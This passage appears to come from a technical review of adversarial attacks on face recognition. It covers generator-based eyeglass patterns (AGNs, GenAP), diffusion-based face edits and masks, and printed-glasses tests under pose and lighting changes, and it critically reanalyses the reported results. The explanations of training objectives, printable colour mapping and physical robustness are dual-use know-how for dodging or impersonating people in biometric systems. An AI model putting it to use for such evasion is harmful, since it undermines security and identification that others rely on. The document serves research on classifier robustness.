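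On handwritten digits, AdvGAN succeeded in 98.3% of attacks with the full loss, 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% with only the misclassification term and a plain penalty on the size of the change. The realism requirement therefore made the attack more effective, which suggests that realism and misclassification need not conflict. However, the test involved limited changes to whole images and did not measure how real the digits looked to people.

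AdvGAN also has a version for attackers who can only send images to the target network and observe its answers. It trains a substitute classifier to imitate the target, which stays fixed, and alternates between improving the generator against the substitute and retraining the substitute on the target's answers to the generator's new images. Against one digit classifier, 93.4% of attacks succeeded with this joint training, compared with 30.7% when the substitute was trained once in advance.

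The generators in both earlier methods start from a particular image and make limited changes that may fall anywhere in it, so nobody could wear them. An AGN's generator starts from random numbers and draws only the glasses, with no limit on how strong their colours are, while the rest of the face stays the same. AdvGAN's discriminator receives whole images, so it can penalise a digit that no longer looks like a digit. An AGN's discriminator receives only pictures of glasses, so it can't detect that a design looks odd on the wearer.

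### The objective

The AGN's generator has to satisfy the discriminator and fool the recogniser at once. Sharif and colleagues write this as

$$\min_G \; \text{Loss}_G - \kappa \sum_{z} \text{Loss}_F\bigl(x + G(z)\bigr)$$

$\text{Loss}_G$ is the standard generator loss, which falls as the discriminator's scores for the generated glasses rise. The photograph of the wearer is $x$, and $G(z)$ is the pair of glasses that the generator draws from the latent vector $z$. The plus sign is shorthand, since the program replaces the pixels under the frame instead of adding to them. Despite its name, $\text{Loss}_F$ is a quantity the attacker wants to increase, which is why it has a minus sign in front. For impersonation and dodging respectively, it is

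$$F_{c_t} - \sum_{i \neq t} F_{c_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i \neq x} F_{c_i} - F_{c_x}$$

where $F_{c_i}$ is the recogniser's output for person $i$, $c_t$ is the target and $c_x$ is the wearer.

Both expressions become simpler when the recogniser ends in a softmax layer, which converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the target's probability is $p$, the probabilities of everyone else add up to $1 - p$, and the impersonation term is

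$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

The impersonation term runs from −1, when the recogniser gives the target a probability of 0, to 1, when it gives the target a probability of 1. A probability of 0.01 gives −0.98, and a probability of 0.92 gives 0.84. The term doesn't depend on whether the system lists ten people or 143, or on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. Similarly, the dodging term is $1 - 2q$, where $q$ is the probability the recogniser gives the wearer.

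Sharif and colleagues chose this form because training converged faster than with the softmax loss from 2016 or another common alternative. They give no theoretical reason, but the AGN objective gives most weight to photographs in which the target's probability $p$ is near 0.5, whereas the softmax loss in its usual form, $-\log p$, gives most weight to those with the lowest $p$. For example, if a small change to the glasses raises the target's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by the same amount in two photographs, one with $p$ at 0.5 and the other at 0.01, then $2p - 1$ increases about 25 times as much for the first, while $-\log p$ falls about twice as much for the second.

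The constant $\kappa$ balances realism against misclassification, but it multiplies the misclassification term in the formula above and the realism gradient in the paper's training algorithm. A larger value therefore favours fooling the recogniser in the formula but realism in the algorithm. Sharif and colleagues used 0.25 in the algorithm, which gives realism a quarter of the weight and misclassification three quarters. In the formula, the same value would give realism four times the weight of misclassification. Sharif's thesis repeats both versions.

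### The training algorithm

The program starts with a set of photographs of the wearer, a collection of pictures of real glasses, the fixed recogniser, and a generator and discriminator that have already had some training. It divides the collection at random into batches. One pass through all the batches is an epoch. For each batch, the program goes through these steps:

1. It draws one latent vector for each picture in the batch, and the generator turns each vector into a pair of glasses.
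2. It puts the generated glasses together with the real ones.
3. On even-numbered turns, it updates the discriminator so that real glasses score higher and generated ones lower, and then moves on to the next batch.
4. On odd-numbered turns, it checks whether the glasses already fool the recogniser in the desired way. If they do, training ends and the program returns the generator.
5. If they do not, it calculates $d_1$, the change to the pixels of the generated glasses that would most quickly improve their scores from the discriminator.
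6. It picks photographs of the wearer at random, draws the glasses onto them and runs them through the recogniser. From the output it calculates $d_2$, the change to the same pixels that would most quickly raise $\text{Loss}_F$.
7. It scales the longer of the two gradients down to the length of the shorter one.
8. It combines them into $d = \kappa \, d_1 + (1 - \kappa) \, d_2$.
9. It backpropagates $d$ through the generator and adjusts the generator's weights so that the glasses change in roughly that direction.

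Training also ends when the program reaches the maximum number of epochs. Sharif and colleagues used a strict version of the test in step 4 for glasses they intended to print. The average probability assigned to the wearer had to fall below 0.005 for dodging, or the average assigned to the target had to exceed 0.990 for impersonation.

Direct optimisation changes the pixels themselves, whereas generator training calculates how the pixels should change and then adjusts the generator's weights to produce that change. Every design depends on the same weights, so an update based on one batch also alters all the other glasses the generator could draw.

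### One update in numbers

The scaling in step 7 is needed because the two gradients can differ greatly in size. A gradient's length, or Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the realism gradient $d_1$ has a norm of 4 and the misclassification gradient $d_2$ has a norm of 0.5. The program scales $d_1$ down to a norm of 0.5 and leaves $d_2$ as it is. With $\kappa$ at 0.25, realism then contributes a change of length 0.125 and misclassification one of length 0.375. The table shows how they combine with and without the scaling.

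| Directions of $d_1$ and $d_2$ | Combined change | Without scaling |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5, in the shared direction | 1.375, in the shared direction |
| Perpendicular | 0.395, at 18° to $d_2$ | 1.068, at 21° to $d_1$ |
| Opposite | 0.25, along $d_2$ | 0.625, along $d_1$ |

Scaling makes the influence of realism and misclassification match their assigned weights, so misclassification outweighs realism when the two directly conflict. Without scaling, realism would have the greater influence despite having only a quarter of the weight.

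The same arithmetic gives a general rule. If both gradients have norm $n$ after scaling and the angle between them is $\theta$, the combined change moves the pixels by

$$n\,(0.75 + 0.25\cos\theta) \;\text{ along } d_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad n\,(0.25 + 0.75\cos\theta) \;\text{ along } d_1$$

At this setting, the first quantity is always positive, so every requested change should help to fool the recogniser, at least if the step is small. The second is positive only when $\theta$ is less than about 109.5 degrees, so realism improves only if the two gradients don't conflict too strongly. The generator may not produce exactly the requested change, because it can change only its weights.

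Scaling the larger gradient down to the smaller norm, rather than scaling the smaller one up, also avoids turning a nearly flat gradient into a large and mostly arbitrary step. But the overall length matters less than the direction, because Adam, the optimiser the researchers used, largely sets its own step sizes.

### The data replace the formulas

The AGN objective has no term for smoothness or printability. Apart from causing misclassification, any property the researchers want the glasses to have must be present in the pictures used as real examples to train the discriminator.

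Sharif and colleagues collected these pictures through Google's search interface. They made 430 queries, combining "eyeglasses" and its synonyms with colours, brands such as Prada and styles such as "geek" or "tortoise shell". The 26,520 results included cups, vases and company logos, as well as glasses on models or against dark backgrounds, which were hard for generative networks to imitate. The researchers labelled 250 images by hand and trained a classifier to keep only unworn glasses on a white background. They tuned it to accept no unsuitable images, which meant that it also rejected about a third of the suitable ones. This left 8,340 images, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked some of them by hand.

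Those glasses still came in many shapes and orientations, which made them difficult to align with a face during training. The researchers located the frame in each image, which was easy against a white background, and transferred its colours and texture to the frame shape they had used in 2016. They used a texture-synthesis algorithm by Efros and Leung, which extends a texture sample over a new area. The algorithm gives a slightly different result each time, so they ran it twice per image and produced 16,680 pictures.

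To make the designs printable, the researchers printed a chart of all 16.8 million colours that an image file can specify, photographed it and found the smallest convex region of colour space containing every colour in the photograph. They then changed each colour in the 16,680 pictures to the nearest one in that region. This method uses the printer's whole range, but it assumes that any mixture of printable colours is also printable. The 2016 penalty compared each pixel with only 30 printable colours.

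The examples the generator learns to imitate include tortoiseshell, which the smoothness penalty would discourage. But the frame has the same shape in every picture, so the discriminator learns only which colours and textures are realistic.

The data make printable colours more likely but don't guarantee them, because the colours can drift once the program starts training the generator to cause misclassification. In the printed tests, some impersonations failed mainly because many pixels were close to pure black or pure white, which the printer could not reproduce. The researchers then tried a different target.

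### The generator and its pretraining

Sharif and colleagues based the generator on the Deep Convolutional GAN, a compact design known for sharp images. They tried several sizes of latent vector and chose 25 numbers, each between −1 and 1, because this gave the best-looking and most varied glasses. The first layer expands the 25 numbers into a grid of 4 by 11 cells with 160 values in each. Four more layers each double the height and width to produce a colour image of 64 by 176 pixels. The discriminator has much the same structure in reverse and ends in a single score.

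The layer sizes imply that the generator has about 600,000 weights, compared with roughly 268 million in the original VGG recogniser. AGN training adjusts about sixty times as many numbers as direct optimisation, but it yields a family of patterns, any of which a user can produce by choosing 25 values.

Before involving the recogniser, the researchers trained the generator and discriminator as an ordinary GAN on the 16,680 pictures for 200 epochs. They set the discriminator's target for real glasses at 0.9 instead of 1, a standard way to keep it from becoming overconfident. The generator could then draw realistic glasses with no adversarial effect, and the researchers saved both networks as the starting point for every attack. Adversarial training used a quarter of the pretraining learning rate.

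### Longer training made the glasses look worse

Sharif and colleagues limited adversarial training to one epoch because glasses from longer runs no longer looked ordinary. If they used batches of 260 pictures, as in pretraining, one epoch had about 64 batches. Training updates the generator on every second batch, so it would have had at most about 32 updates after the 200 epochs of pretraining.

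This limit matters to the main argument for the method, because further training should do no harm if the discriminator can keep the designs ordinary by itself. But three quarters of the weight is on misclassification, so the generator can move away from real designs whenever the misclassification and realism gradients conflict. Much of the realism may therefore come from pretraining and from stopping before the generator has changed much. Repeating the last epoch without the realism gradient and comparing the glasses would test this. The researchers tried several values of $\kappa$ and of the learning rate, but they report only the combination that best balanced success, realism and running time.

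Some later work avoids discriminators. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which concerns adversarial patches for traffic signs, argues that training a generator against a discriminator often causes conflicting gradients and instability, and that the problem is worse when the position and shape of the patch are fixed, as they are for an eyeglass frame. Its generator instead learns from fixed penalties on colour, texture and frequency. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) starts from a seed picture and adds two penalties to the misclassification loss. One grows as the patch moves away from the seed picture. The other is a perceptual loss, which uses the internal features of a frozen image classifier to keep the patch looking natural.

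A fixed penalty gives the generator a stable goal during training, but someone has to choose the seed picture or the textures. A discriminator removes the need for that choice but requires a large, well-prepared collection of examples.

The original combination also remains in use. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) trains a patch generator with the loss

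$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\log D(G(z))\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{adv}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term is the alternative generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014, and the second is a misclassification loss with a fixed weight. AdvMakeup, which Wei and colleagues describe in their survey, combines the two approaches. It uses a GAN to paint adversarial eye shadow, with fixed penalties on style and content.

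### More designs, with a low yield

Direct optimisation produces one pattern per run, so a different starting colour or a new target requires another run. A trained generator produces a new pattern from each latent vector almost instantly. Sharif and colleagues think this diversity also helps developers, who could use the patterns to test a recogniser or train a more robust one.

Baluja and Fischer had made a similar claim for their networks. But each network returns only one output for a given image, so the variety in their examples came from using different networks and target classes. One network learned to add nearly the same ghostly football to every picture. A generator that takes random numbers as input can produce many designs for the same person, unless training has made it map all those numbers to the same image.

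The evidence for diversity comes mostly from handwritten digits. Sharif and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images, and it classified 99.48% of the test images correctly. They also trained ten ordinary generators, one per digit, then trained each further as an AGN to produce images that, for example, look like a 3 to a person but that the recogniser takes for another digit. There was no original image to alter and no limit on the size of a change.

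The ten generators produced 600,000 images, and the recogniser misclassified about 50,000 of them (8.34%). Many of these were probably badly drawn, so the researchers looked for the legible ones automatically. They multiplied the discriminator's score for each image by the probability that the recogniser gave to the correct digit, and kept the 10% with the highest products. That left 5,004 images, or one in every 120 generated.

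To measure diversity, the researchers calculated the average Euclidean distance between pairs of images of the same digit. It was 8.34 for the adversarial images and 9.25 for the training set (the match between 8.34 and the percentage above is a coincidence). By this measure, the adversarial images were about 90% as varied as real handwriting. The measure is crude, though, because even a slight sideways shift of a digit produces a large distance.

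More than nine in ten of the images did not fool the recogniser, so AGN training does not make every output adversarial. It is also unclear how much of the 8.34% yield is due to adversarial training, because ordinary generators draw some malformed digits too, and the paper gives no misclassification rate for them. The recogniser's 0.52% error rate on real test digits is not a fair baseline for generated ones.

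The 5,004 images are also disproportionately ones that the recogniser nearly classified correctly, because the product is highest when the correct digit's probability is close to 0.5, the maximum for a misclassified image. This is reasonable for a test of legibility, since a digit that the recogniser nearly classified as a 3 is more likely to look like a 3 to a person. But the filter removes many of the images that the recogniser misclassified with confidence, including any that a person could have read easily.

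A yield of one in 120 is hardly an obstacle for a developer who wants extra training data, because generating images takes very little computation and the filter is automatic. The 5,004 images would enlarge the set of 55,000 digits used to train the recogniser by about 9%. Someone who needs a single pair of glasses can also generate many and keep the best. For each printed attack, Sharif and colleagues took 48 designs from the trained generator, tested them digitally and printed the most successful one. They chose 48 because that many seemed to cover most of the patterns a generator could produce, so adversarial glasses probably varied much less than the digit experiment would suggest.

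## The case for searching within a generator trained beforehand

AGN training changes the generator's weights for every new attack. Xiao and colleagues instead take a fixed generator that other researchers have already trained on photographs of faces, and search its outputs for one that fools the recogniser. Their aim was to make attacks computed on a substitute recogniser work on other recognisers, rather than to make the patterns realistic. They argue that a pattern computed pixel by pixel fits the substitute too closely to work well on a different recogniser, and that a generator's limited range of outputs reduces this problem.

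### Overfitting to the substitute

A model overfits when it matches peculiarities of its training data that do not recur in new data, and an adversarial pattern can overfit a recogniser in a similar way. With nearly 10,000 colour values to adjust, a program can find many patterns that fool the substitute. Some imitate features that most recognisers respond to, while others exploit quirks of one network's weights. Both kinds can score equally well on the substitute, so the optimisation does not favour the patterns that transfer to other recognisers.

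Xiao and colleagues looked for overfitting in a strong version of direct optimisation, which takes 400 steps, uses momentum, randomly transforms the image and blurs the gradient. They found two signs of it.

How well the attack transferred to other models depended on the starting image. The researchers first filled the frame area with the wearer's own face from the photograph and adjusted the pixels from there, then tried starting from the target's face instead. Both versions fooled ArcFace, the substitute model, for all 400 pairs of celebrity portraits. But starting from the target's face raised the success rate from 36.75% to 49.75% on CosFace and from 27.25% to 34.25% on FaceNet.

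The other sign was that transfer rose and then fell as the researchers raised the cap on how far each colour value could move from its starting value. Impersonation of CosFace and FaceNet became more successful up to a cap of about 40 intensity levels out of 255, and less successful above that. A higher cap only adds options, so it cannot make the best available pattern worse. The extra freedom evidently led the program to patterns more specific to ArcFace.

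The test of starting images changed the region of the search as well as its starting point. Both versions had a cap of 40 levels, measured from the starting image, so the second could never move far from the target's face. The researchers address this in a footnote, which says that an uncapped search from the wearer's face could have reached the same pattern, yet transferred even less well than the capped one. This supports their conclusion, but it also suggests that staying close to a real face is useful in itself.

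The evidence for the peak comes only from impersonation. For dodging, the researchers set the cap at 255, which imposes no limit. Their version of direct optimisation also lacks a total variation penalty, which would be another way to narrow the search. Singh and colleagues' smoothness penalty nearly doubled the success of their printed black-box attacks, so an attacker may get part of the benefit without a generator.

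### From a latent vector to a pair of frames

Xiao and colleagues call their method GenAP, for generative adversarial patch. It solves

$$\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}_g(x, x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \odot (1-M) = x_s \odot (1-M), \quad x \odot M = h(s) \odot M$$

$x_s$ is the photograph of the wearer, $x$ is the altered version and $x_t$ is the photograph the recogniser compares it with. The mask $M$ is 1 for pixels inside the frames and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The first condition keeps everything outside the frames unchanged. The second requires everything inside them to come from $h(s)$, the face that the generator $h$ draws from the latent vector $s$. For dodging, $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the squared distance between the feature vectors that the substitute $g$ computes for $x$ and $x_t$, and for impersonation it is the negative of that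 squared distance. Direct optimisation solves this problem without the second condition.

The algorithm is short:

1. The program draws a latent vector at random.
2. The generator, a network called StyleGAN2, turns the vector into a picture of a face.
3. The program cuts out the part of the picture under the eyeglass-shaped mask and pastes it onto the wearer's photograph.
4. The substitute computes a feature vector for the result, and the program measures its distance from that of the comparison photograph.
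5. The program backpropagates through the recogniser, the mask and the generator to find how each number in the latent vector affects the distance.
6. It adjusts the latent vector slightly and returns to step 2.

After 100 rounds, the program keeps the last pattern. StyleGAN2's weights stay the same throughout. The search doesn't constrain the rest of the generated face, because that part never reaches the recogniser.

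### Why the choice of latent space matters

A search could adjust several sets of numbers in StyleGAN2. The original input is a list of 512 random numbers from a space called Z. A small network inside the generator converts this list into another 512 numbers, in a space called W, where features of the face are easier to change independently. The generator then draws the face in layers, from coarse shape to fine texture, and normally gives every layer the same list from W. In W+, each layer gets its own list, so the search can combine the broad shape of one face with the colouring of another. StyleGAN2 also takes random noise at each layer, which varies small details such as the placement of individual hairs.

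The table compares these spaces for white-box impersonation, where Xiao and colleagues both computed and tested the frames on ArcFace. The counts are for the standard version of StyleGAN2, which generates images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Space | What the search adjusts | Numbers to adjust | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | The original input | 512 | 41.75% |
| W | One converted vector for all layers | 512 | 95.75% |
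| W+ | A separate converted vector for each layer | 9,216 | 100% |
| Noise | Small random details | About 2.8 million | 20.75% |

A search can fail even with full knowledge of the recogniser if none of the faces it can reach has the right colours in the right places under the frames. Xiao and colleagues call this a lack of capacity, and attribute the success of W+ to its many degrees of freedom. But the number of degrees of freedom is a poor guide to capacity. Noise has by far the most and did worst, because it changes only details. W+ has nearly as many as direct optimisation had for the 2016 frames, so the range of faces the generator can draw limits the pattern there.

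The results may also understate how well a search in Z can work. The researchers list one setting for all their searches, 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, which lets each number move by only about 1 in total. A longer search might succeed more often.

Searching even a good latent space can somewhat lower the success rate on the substitute model. With FaceNet as the substitute, GenAP impersonated the target in 90.25% of pairs, compared with 97.75% for direct optimisation. The drop was much larger when Xiao and colleagues applied the idea to photographs of ordinary objects with a different generator, BigGAN. For a square patch covering 7% of the image, about the same share as the 2016 frames, direct optimisation succeeded in 89.9% of white-box attacks and the generator search in 11%.

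### No judge of realism during the attack

An AGN and GenAP both backpropagate through a fixed recogniser into a generator, but they change different things when they get there.

| | AGN | GenAP |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to train the generator | 16,680 pictures of eyeglass frames | Photographs of faces |
| When the generator learns | Before the attack and again during it | Only before the attack |
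| What the attack adjusts | The weights of the generator and discriminator | The latent vector |
| Judge of realism during the attack | The discriminator | None |

StyleGAN2 was also trained with a discriminator, but GenAP does not use it. Nor does the GenAP objective have a term that keeps the latent vector close to those used in training, and W+ contains many combinations that did not occur in training. Any realism in the result comes from the generator's fixed weights.

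GenAP also takes less work to set up than an AGN, because the attacker doesn't need a collection of glasses or have to train a network. But each search yields only one pattern, whereas a trained AGN can produce many.

### Frames made of facial features

The generator's training images have the most effect on how the glasses look. An AGN starts from a generator that produces tortoiseshell and striped frames. GenAP's generator produces faces, so its frames show fragments of facial features, cut off at the edge of the mask.

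Xiao and colleagues searched within a face generator because they expected different recognisers to respond in similar ways to facial features. Their results mostly support this. GenAP transferred better than direct optimisation in most of their digital tests, and a version of StyleGAN2 trained on cars fooled ArcFace nearly as often as one trained on faces but transferred far less well to other recognisers. So the pattern transfers well only if the generator draws the kind of thing the recognisers were built to analyse.

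Wei and colleagues credit restrictions of this kind with improving both transfer and realism. The two may well improve together for a patch that blends into the skin, but eyeglasses that look like part of a face do not look like a pair from a shop. A generative model can therefore improve an attack without making the accessory look ordinary.

Searching within a generator trained on glasses would produce more realistic designs. But the result with cars suggests that the patterns would transfer less well. The generator that Sharif and colleagues built also takes only 25 numbers as input, so without further training, its range of patterns might be too narrow to fool even a known recogniser.

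A search can be restricted without a neural generator. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, AT3D adjusts the coefficients of a 3D Morphable Model, a statistical model of human faces, to produce a textured surface that someone can 3D-print and wear on the face. According to Wei and colleagues, searching these few coefficients instead of the full surface avoided poor solutions and improved black-box transfer.

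### Diffusion models in place of GANs

In many attacks on face recognition from 2025 and 2026, a diffusion model does the work that StyleGAN2 did in GenAP. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To edit a photograph, a program first compresses it into a smaller array of numbers, $z$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

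The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ ranges from 1 (no noise) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). At 0.25, for example, the program multiplies the photograph by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87. The model estimates the noise, the program removes it, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. The face can hardly change if too little noise is added, but too much makes the result lose the structure of the original.

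In *DiffAttack*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) keep the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 frozen and train a small adapter for each pair of source and target faces. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the model's large ones. For a 640 by 640 matrix, which has 409,600 weights, an adapter of the size they use would have 20,480. In each of 45 training steps, the program adds a fixed amount of noise to the source photograph, removes it in one go and gives the resulting face to three recognisers. The loss rewards similarity to the target, movement of the feature vector in the direction from source to target, and dissimilarity from the source. The researchers then test the image on a fourth recogniser not used in training.

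In tests on 1,000 portraits from each of two collections, DiffAttack succeeded in 84.86% of impersonations on average, with 62.63% on FaceNet and up to 95.03% on MobileFace. By comparison, unaltered photographs passed as the target in 4.31% of cases. The thresholds in these tests allowed one false accept in 100. Far fewer of the images would probably pass at the rate of one in a million used in the police mugshot test.

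DiffAttack falls between GenAP and an AGN because it keeps the large model fixed and trains a small set of added weights during the attack. Its loss has no term for realism, so it relies on the starting photograph, the frozen weights and the short training to keep the face natural.

*Adv-TGD* (2026), by the same two researchers, adds more controls. It uses the same diffusion model and adapter settings, but a soft mask confines the changes to the face. A vision-language model writes a description of the target to guide the edit. After 65 steps, the program pastes the edited face back into the original photograph. The average success rate was 85.90%. Structural similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.981, compared with 0.961 for DiffAttack.

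Ahmadieh and Karimian give conflicting advice about masks. In *DiffAttack*, they argue that masks leave visible halos, which editing the whole image avoids. In *Adv-TGD*, editing the whole image distorted the background, and their mask raised the attack's success rate on one recogniser from 88.5% to 91%. Average success rates differ by only about one percentage point, so using a mask seems to affect how the image looks more than how often the attack succeeds.

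Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flux-Guard*, come closer to GenAP. They freeze a newer model, FLUX.1, and adjust the latent representation of the image directly by gradient, in the last five of 25 denoising steps. Unlike GenAP, their method checks appearance as it goes. It measures the visible distortion $p$ by comparing the image with an unattacked version, and gives the attack a weight of

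$$\omega = 0.05 + \frac{0.95}{1 + e^{20(p-0.3)}}$$

The weight is 0.89 at a distortion of 0.2 and 0.16 at a distortion of 0.4. This adjustment raised success on FaceNet from 46.5% to 62.9%. Average success across four recognisers was 86.5% on one set of portraits and 75.6% on another.

DiffAttack, Adv-TGD and Flux-Guard all edit pictures of faces, and none produces a wearable object. Flux-Guard can draw glasses onto a person in response to a text prompt, but the glasses exist only in the picture. Its developers intend for people to post the edited picture online to hinder recognition there, but a camera pointed at the person would still record their unaltered face.

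### Diffusion models that design something to wear

Diffusion-made accessories are much rarer, and Wei and colleagues describe none in their survey of wearables. *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents one such accessory, a face mask. The method blends the latent representations of the wearer's and the target's faces, then uses gradients to move the blend away from the wearer and towards the target. At each step it fits the decoded pattern to a 3D reconstruction of the wearer's face. Like GenAP's frames, the mask therefore starts from facial features rather than an ordinary fabric design.

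In digital tests with 500 pairs of faces from each of two collections, SAP-DIFF succeeded in 93.2% to 98% of impersonations. These rates are better read as white-box results, because the published algorithm follows the gradient of a loss that includes the attacked recogniser. The researchers present the attack as black-box, needing only the feature vectors the recogniser returns, but those vectors alone do not supply that gradient. When the team computed masks on FaceNet and tried them on three commercial services, success fell to between 0% and 6%. All these results come from digital images, though the researchers suggest that someone could print and wear the masks.

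Other diffusion-made wearables have different targets, such as the T-shirt patches against person detectors in Wang, Ma and Jiang's *BadPatch* (2024). *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* tests how much a natural look weakens attacks on systems that match pedestrians across cameras. Its generator either produces patches without restrictions or feeds its output into a frozen diffusion model, which keeps the patch looking natural. Against the recogniser used for training, both versions nearly always prevented a correct match. Against a different recogniser, the top match was still correct 87% of the time with the natural-looking patch and 5% with the unrestricted one, compared with 97% without a patch.

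Here the restricted pattern transferred far less well, the reverse of what Xiao and colleagues found. The two results are compatible if transfer depends on what the pattern is restricted to. StyleGAN2 confined GenAP to facial features, which face recognisers have in common, whereas a general-purpose diffusion model confines a patch only to natural-looking pictures, much as the generator trained on cars did.

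## Does a generator make printed glasses more effective?

The most direct evidence is Sharif and colleagues' 2019 comparison of AGNs with their own 2016 method, first on digital images and then on people wearing printed glasses. With printed glasses, AGNs did much better than the 2016 method. But the two methods differed in more than the generator, and most of the difference in dodging came from one of the three wearers.

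### No advantage in digital images

In the digital test, the program drew glasses onto photographs of people the recogniser was trained to identify, 10 people for each of the small recognisers and 20 for each of the large ones. A dodge counted only if the recogniser gave the wearer a probability below 0.01, and an impersonation only if it gave the target more than 0.92. AGNs and direct optimisation both dodged in every attempt. On the 143-person VGG recogniser, AGNs succeeded in 88% of impersonation attempts and direct optimisation in 98%. On the 143-person OpenFace recogniser, the figures were 90% and 88%.

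Direct optimisation had an easier task here than in 2016, because the researchers dropped its other requirements, such as printable colours, and it only had to fool the recogniser. The AGNs still had to satisfy the discriminator too. The test therefore shows that requiring realism did little to reduce the AGNs' success, but it provides no evidence that a generator finds stronger patterns. If anything, direct optimisation was ahead on VGG, though the AGN figure has a standard error of five percentage points. The dodging results can't distinguish the methods, since neither can exceed 100%.

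This fits the mathematical argument for searching over pixels directly. When the attacker has full knowledge of the recogniser and doesn't need to print the pattern, the search can easily find one that works.

Sharif and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to test robustness. PGD adjusts pixels too, but after each step it limits how far each colour value can be from its starting point. Dodging succeeded in 37% to 85% of attempts, depending on the recogniser, and impersonation in fewer than 13%. They suspect that the limit was too tight. Tight limits suit faint changes to a whole image, not changes confined to a pair of glasses. A comparison with PGD alone would therefore have made the generator look far stronger than it is.

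The shape of the frames mattered little. The researchers trained AGNs for six other shapes, and three of them worked about as well as the original. Having several shapes to choose from did not raise the overall success rate.

### Teaching the program about pose and light

To test printed glasses, Sharif and colleagues trained each generator on many photographs of the wearer, as they had done for direct optimisation in 2016. They added a model of head pose and, for some tests, a model of lighting.

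The pose model relies on a 3D-printed pair of frames with green dots on them. Each wearer put these on and moved their head up and down, from side to side and in a circle while the researchers took 45 photographs. From the positions of the dots in a photograph $x$, the program works out a projective transformation $\theta_x$, which shifts, scales and skews a flat drawing of the glasses so that it fits the face in perspective. The generator $G$ then trains on

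$$\text{Loss}_F\bigl(x + \theta_x(G(z))\bigr)$$

instead of $\text{Loss}_F(x + G(z))$, where $z$ is the latent vector and $\text{Loss}_F$ measures how well the glasses fool the recogniser. When the wearer turns to one side, the far half of the frame takes up fewer pixels in the picture, and the training takes this into account. The small random shifts and rotations of the 2016 method imitate glasses that slip, but not a head that turns.

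The lighting model does something similar for colour. The researchers measured how the glasses' colours changed with the brightness of the room and fitted polynomials of degree three to the changes. For a single colour channel, such a polynomial has the form

$$c' = a_0 + a_1 c + a_2 c^2 + a_3 c^3$$

where $c$ is the value under ordinary light, $c'$ is the value under brighter or dimmer light, and the four constants come from the measurements. Before drawing the glasses onto a photograph, the program adjusts their colours to the light in which the photograph was taken.

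Both models are differentiable, so the program can pass gradients back through them to either the generator or individual pixels. Neither model therefore needs a generator, which matters when explaining the printed results.

### Three people in printed glasses

The wearers were the same three authors as in 2016, and the labels A, B and C below refer to the same people as in the earlier table. Each attempted dodging and impersonation against four recognisers (the small and large versions of VGG and OpenFace), for a total of 12 attacks of each kind. The researchers attached the printed pattern to the 3D-printed frames and filmed the wearer in much the same indoor conditions as in 2016. They tested every third frame of the video, about 75 frames per attack.

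The wearers moved their heads through about 13 degrees up and down and 17 degrees from side to side, on average. By comparison, head positions in two random photographs from the same celebrity collection differ by about 12 degrees vertically and 15 degrees horizontally.

Sharif and colleagues report that dodging succeeded in an average of 97% of frames with the AGNs and 67% with the 2016 method. For impersonation, they report 70% and 31%, although the 12 AGN rates in their table average 68%. The 70% figure seems to be left over from the 2018 version of the paper, in which two of those rates were higher.

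The averages look different when split by wearer. Each figure in this table is the mean over the four recognisers, calculated from the published rates.

| Wearer | Dodging, AGN | Dodging, 2016 method | Impersonation, AGN | Impersonation, 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.5% | 95.5% | 70.0% | 49.5% |
| B | 99.0% | 95.3% | 63.5% | 42.5% |
| C | 94.8% | 9.0% | 69.3% | 0% |

Wearer C accounts for 93% of the gap in dodging between the AGNs and the 2016 method. For A and B together, the AGNs averaged about 99% and the 2016 method about 95%. The 2016 method did slightly better for both wearers against the ten-person VGG recogniser.

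The researchers compared the methods across all 12 attacks and found the dodging gap statistically significant (p = 0.03). But the 12 results are not independent, because each of the three wearers made four of the attacks. Averaging each wearer's results first leaves three pairs of numbers, and the same test then gives a p-value of about 0.38.

It isn't clear why the older method failed so badly for C. In 2016, C needed larger frames to dodge the ten-person recogniser but not the 143-person one. In the 2019 rerun, C's dodging rate was zero against the VGG successors of both. The extra training on faces with glasses could have made dodging harder, but A and B still had rates of 87% and 82% against the new 143-person VGG network. The AGNs may have overcome a difficulty specific to C's face, or something may have gone wrong with C's photographs, alignment or prints in the rerun. Computing and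 printing a second set of glasses for C would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence for the AGNs is stronger on impersonation. C still accounts for about 63% of the gap between the two methods, but A and B averaged 67% with the AGNs and 46% with the 2016 method. The 2016 method did not do better in any of the 12 impersonations, and the two methods tied at 100% in one.

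Some attacks were weak despite the high average. B was recognized as Daniel Radcliffe in only 3% of frames, and A as Ashton Kutcher in 28%. When a match required a minimum probability, four of the 12 AGN impersonations failed in every frame, but the other eight still worked in more than 20% of frames.

### Changing light and a turning head

In a second printed test, Sharif and colleagues put a 150-watt lamp to the wearer's left and used a dimmer to vary the light from about 110 to 850 lux, or roughly from a dim corridor to a bright shop. They computed new glasses from 20 photographs taken at five light levels and collected 40 video frames per attack. The wearers kept their heads still this time. At the four light levels other than ordinary lighting, the AGN glasses succeeded at dodging in 96% of frames and at impersonation in 61%.

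The researchers then repeated C's dodging attempts without the lighting model, still using the generator. The average success rate over the four recognisers fell from 88% to 40%. The drop is large, but with only four pairs of results it is marginally significant (p = 0.06).

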